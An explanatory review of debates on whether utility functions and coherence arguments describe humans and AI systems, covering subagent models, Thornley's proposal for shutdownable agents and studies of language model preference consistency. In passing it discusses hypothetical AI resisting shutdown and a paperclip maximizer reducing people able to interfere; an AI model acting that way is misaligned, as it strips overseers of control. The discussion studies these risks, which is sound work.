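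Some of the strongest bids come from what Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy, calls protectors. These subagents try to prevent a repeat of something that was once catastrophic. Sotala imagines Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. A protector makes him agree to every request, which leaves him no time for his own needs. He can't start refusing, so another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, so that he has an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised.

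On this account, people can change their behaviour when the mind as a whole considers the new behaviour likely enough to be better, no powerful protector blocks it, and they have enough slack in their lives to evaluate it. When people fail to do what they think is best, their subagents disagree about what is best.

Sotala then says the bidding amounts to "an implicit expected utility calculation". A bid's strength depends on how likely the subsystem thinks an action is to be best and on how important that subsystem's concerns are. Suppose Eric's planning subsystem is 80% confident that he should refuse a request, and its bids have a weight of 1. A protector is only 20% confident that he should agree, but its bids have a weight of 10, so it wins by 2 to 0.8.

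This makes it hard to call Sotala an opponent of expected utility, even for humans. But the calculation is only approximate, and its weights vary with the situation, so Eric may act on different utilities when he is frightened than when he is relaxed. Sotala also thinks that evolution and culture set these utilities in ways that favour genetic fitness on average, so Eric would not necessarily endorse them.

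The account also risks explaining any behavior. If a person keeps a bad habit, we can always suppose that some subsystem was unconvinced and that the mind as a whole judged the habit worth keeping. Sotala does cite evidence that doesn't depend on such reasoning. For example, rats under chronic stress rely more on habit and become less sensitive to changes in the value of what their actions get them. This supports a division between habits and goal-directed control, but is only weak evidence for protectors like Eric's.

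### People and machines

In his 2010 post, Sotala was much more favourable to utility functions in AI. He called them a good model for designing an AI, because we want an AI to be predictable, to have stable preferences and to do what we want. Another advantage he gave was that they help us build agents that are immune to Dutch books, though Tyre questions whether such immunity is worth having. One commenter on Sotala's post asked why a utility function would produce all these desirable features. It clearly needn't, since an AI could maximize a stable utility function that nobody would want it to have.

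Tyre extends his doubts to the AI systems that people are likely to create by training. Sotala was writing about an AI whose designers choose its preferences, but developers who train a system don't write its preferences down and may not get the ones they intended. In 2010 Sotala thought utility functions were a bad model for any being that lacked the predictability and stable preferences he wanted in an AI. If a trained AI lacks them, his objection to modeling humans with utility functions also applies to it.

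## Do utility functions describe advanced AI systems well?

Commenters challenged Tyre's guess that few advanced AI systems will be straightforward maximizers, and his view that this has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Researchers have since tested how well utility functions fit language models' choices.

### Can a central argument turn out not to matter?

One commenter was surprised by the claim about danger. They argued that dropping an argument should change something if it helped convince you of a conclusion and the conclusion's defenders call it important, and they asked whether the argument had been redundant all along. They also suggested that Tyre say how far his probabilities would move, instead of treating AI risk as a yes-or-no matter. Tyre gives no such figure in the essay.

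Coherence supports the classic case for AI risk less than people thought. In that case, maximizing most natural utility functions means acquiring power and resources and getting rid of adversaries. Another commenter, paraphrasing Rohin Shah, points out that all coherent behaviour fits some utility function, but this doesn't imply that most coherent behaviour is power-seeking.

The argument that a coherent AI would be dangerous also assumes that the AI cares about outcomes in the wider world that power would help it secure. Money-pump arguments don't support that assumption, so Tyre can reject them and still hold it. But if he once thought that any capable system was bound to become a maximizer, he now has to argue that the particular systems people build will have dangerous goals. Unless he has other evidence for that, he should be at least a little less confident that they will be dangerous.

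### Will a modest agent turn into a maximizer?

Tyre doubts the argument that even a system built to settle for a good-enough result will come under pressure to maximize. For example, an AI might get a utility of 1 for making at least 100 paperclips and 0 for making fewer. It makes 100 and is 99% sure that it counted correctly. A recount would raise this to 99.9%, so it counts again. Spare paperclips, better sensors and fewer people able to interfere would each make it slightly more certain of having at least 100.

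The AI keeps going only because it compares 99% with 99.9% and always takes the higher number. If it stopped at 99%, it would have no reason to recount. So the example assumes the AI is an expected utility maximizer with an undemanding utility function, which is the assumption Tyre is questioning.

A commenter defends the pressure to maximize without assuming this. In the commenter's example, someone who wants to get to the moon decides she needs a million dollars and some rocket fuel, and later that she needs to learn calculus. Whenever she finds a faster way to learn calculus, she switches to it. The commenter concludes that an intelligent agent with such intermediate goals does a lot of maximizing internally and won't want to lose its rocket money to a money pump. The argument is convincing for the intermediate goals but weaker for the final one, since she can stop once she reaches the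 moon.

Another commenter compares an untrained mind to a rocky mountain. Consistent incentives wear parts of it smooth and leave the rest rough, and a utility function describes the system well in the smooth parts. On this view, a model trained heavily on programming might be efficient and consistent at programming but have inconsistent preferences about everything else. The model could remove these inconsistencies itself, but the commenter thinks less drastic changes would usually be enough to avoid exploitation.

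### Does utility theory improve on talk about goals?

Two other commenters debated what utility theory adds to the everyday idea that agents have goals and beliefs. One was sceptical and thought the everyday idea sometimes works better, because many people follow moral rules such as "don't lie", which are simple to state but very complicated to write as a utility function over outcomes.

The defender mainly answered that utility theory is formal, and that in any formal treatment "naive goal theory doesn't show up to the debate". The sceptic did not object to developing a formal theory in the hope that it would eventually overtake intuition, but did object to assuming that it already had. Behaviourism was more formal than intuitive psychology but, in the sceptic's view, less correct. It still contributed a lot to reinforcement learning, so a theory can be useful for some purposes but misleading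 as the main way to think about a subject.

The defender also proposed a way to make utility theory testable. Any behaviour fits some utility function, but most of those functions are extremely complicated. If we count only simple ones, the theory becomes a prediction that highly capable agents will tend to behave in ways that simple utility functions explain, even where no simple policy does.

A list of a strong chess program's moves in every position would be enormous, while "it tries to win" is short and still useful in a position nobody has seen before. For a thermostat, "turn on the heat below 20 degrees" is already a short policy, so a utility function adds nothing.

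The defender thought that people's behaviour supports the claim. We explain one another by goals and beliefs as well as by habits, and we probably wouldn't bother if habits alone predicted people well. But the defender wasn't sure what general argument could show that capable agents have simple utility functions. The usual coherence arguments don't show it. The sceptic also doubted that we can learn much from utility theory about the content of an AI's goals, such as whether it will want to obey humans or to fill the universe with tiny humans who say "good job".

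### Compression and markets

Another commenter thinks utility maximization is the right model of goal-directed systems for reasons unrelated to Dutch books. John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth (2021), made this argument in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* four months before Tyre's essay. He defines optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code.

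An efficient code uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for a state x to which it assigns probability P(x), so likely states get short descriptions. For any utility function u, we can choose the code with P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

description length of x = log₂ Z − u(x).

Since log₂ Z is a constant, minimizing the average description length is the same as maximizing expected utility. If three states have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then Z is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and the descriptions take about 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8 bits, one bit less for each extra unit of utility.

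The argument doesn't depend on traders, and the commenter expects it to apply to evolved systems. The commenter admits that the utility function it produces may belong to an outside observer with a God's-eye model of the world, which the system itself may lack. Another weakness is that some code will make almost any behaviour look like compression, just as the 0-or-1 construction makes a rock a maximizer, so we still need to say which codes count.

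The same commenter believes that Dutch book arguments have a loophole. In a market, every trader may maximize her own expected utility, and nobody can pump money from the market as a whole, yet economists have shown that a market isn't always equivalent to a single maximizer. The commenter attributes the loophole to the arguments' assumption that a system has no internal state, and therefore conjectures that markets are the most general kind of unexploitable system.

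Wentworth had argued for this view of markets in an earlier post, but in *Why Not Subagents?* he retracts it. The new post imagines John and David sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David receive random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. Unlike Sotala's voting subagents, they can't produce a cycle, but their joint preferences are incomplete. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the vetoes can keep them from reaching it through anchovy.

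So they sign a contract before the offers arrive. John gives up his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on going from anchovy to pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common, they randomize whether each promise takes effect, with odds that keep their overall chance of ending up with anchovy the same. The contract then only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni. If it moves ten percentage points, each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility. When both promises take effect, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy above mushroom, and a single utility function describes them.

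*Why Not Subagents?* lists several problems with the argument. John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign, which is strange. If they expect different offers, they may not agree on the odds. Even without these problems, a group with an incentive to merge may be unable to write or enforce the contract. The post suggests that for an AI, a designer or the training process might do this instead.

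### Can an agent safely leave gaps in its preferences?

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, thinks agents don't need to fill the gaps in their preferences. The woman who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her wedding album might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she won't accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album.

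After the first swap, this rule makes her act as if she preferred the album to the egg. Which one she favors depends on what she happened to own first, so we couldn't have predicted her choice from a fixed utility function over eggs and albums. This is true even if, as a critic could say, she is completing her preferences one trade at a time. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected more broadly that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of making Dutch book arguments work. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales agrees with Thornley that we can't infer that advanced AI will act like an expected utility maximizer just because it will avoid exploitation.

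Thornley wants to use gaps in an AI's preferences to make it safer. An AI that cares how long it runs has a reason to either resist shutdown or cause it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer earning $10 in a day to earning $5 in a day, but have no preference between either and earning $70 in a week. It should then be unwilling to give anything up to change how long it runs.

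Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, this agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of running for different lengths of time. A utility function would describe much of its behaviour but miss the gap that is supposed to make it safe. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, safety researchers must either give up on using such gaps or find a way around the paper's argument about contracts. So it matters what a trained agent can foresee and whether it can commit itself in advance.

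### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes in both orders and made them choose one from each pair. Then they fitted a utility function that gives each outcome an average utility plus some random variation.

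The utility function predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight ways to answer three comparisons are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes.

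This is evidence against the idea that training leaves a model with a jumble of preferences. It doesn't establish the simplicity claim, since a utility function that assigns a separate number to each of 500 outcomes is not simple. It is also weak evidence of completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treat more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it is unable to compare two outcomes.

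They also compared the fitted utilities with free-form answers to questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. These answers are still hypothetical, and a model could rank outcomes with perfect consistency without ever acting to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the use of a single ranking to represent a model's preferences. They asked seven openly available models to compare every pair from sets of 50 items, varying the wording and presenting each pair in both orders. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose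 to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Their main test checks for a weaker kind of inconsistency than a cycle. If a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. If it does so only 70% of the time, it fails the test even though there is no cycle. The models can therefore fail often even if cycles are as rare as Mazeika and colleagues found. In nearly all cases, the failures were too large to be explained by chance.

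The test also assumes that every item's score is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues let some outcomes be noisier than others. In their model, A could beat B 54% of the time and C 58% of the time while B beats C 99% of the time, all from one underlying ranking. So failing the test doesn't refute their model, though a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete is harder to explain with it.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. In most cases, mixtures of rankings predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking. But the researchers can't rule out errors that are correlated across items, and they haven't confirmed that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

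Cycles may reflect confusion about facts rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed confused about city populations, placing Denver third in some of its inferred rankings and forty-first in another. A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the sacrifice dilemmas, but its choices about jokes required about three. A utility function may describe one part of a model's behaviour well and another part badly, as the comparison with a partly smoothed mountain suggests.

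Asking a model for numbers is a harder test of consistency than asking it for rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. They also asked how much one option's price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

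If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $200 for another, and both cost the same, the second should need a $100 discount to be equally appealing. The models' answers were persistently inconsistent, especially between questions about what the person would pay and questions about discounts, and no single utility function in dollars could reproduce them. This shows that asking a model for numbers in a different way can produce a different utility function. It doesn't show that the models' own preferences are incoherent, because they were guessing someone else's.

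Inconsistency can also enter through training. According to *Back to Blackwell* (2026), language models that judge other models' answers often have cyclic preferences. Some training methods handle this by seeking a policy that the judge prefers as often as possible over its toughest rival. A model trained this way can do well even if no utility function represents the judge's preferences.

### Are AI failures coherent?

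In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate AI models' errors into bias, which is consistent, like arrows that all land to the left of the target, and variance, which is random, like arrows scattered around the bullseye. They define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even among repeated attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions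 was noisy.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The models seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This doesn't necessarily support Tyre, because they mean something different by incoherence. An agent with a perfect utility function but unreliable execution would score high on their measure of incoherence, while one that went around the same preference cycle every time would score low.

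RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper mixes its technical definition of incoherence with the ordinary meaning of the word. He also argues that no result from its experiments could justify conclusions about how hard future AI will be to align. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and fixes.

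The choice of tasks also matters. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with known right answers, and they believe the objectives in these tasks were close to what people intended. They worry that a model trained on the wrong objective would fail more consistently as it became more capable, because its random errors would shrink while the error in the objective remained.
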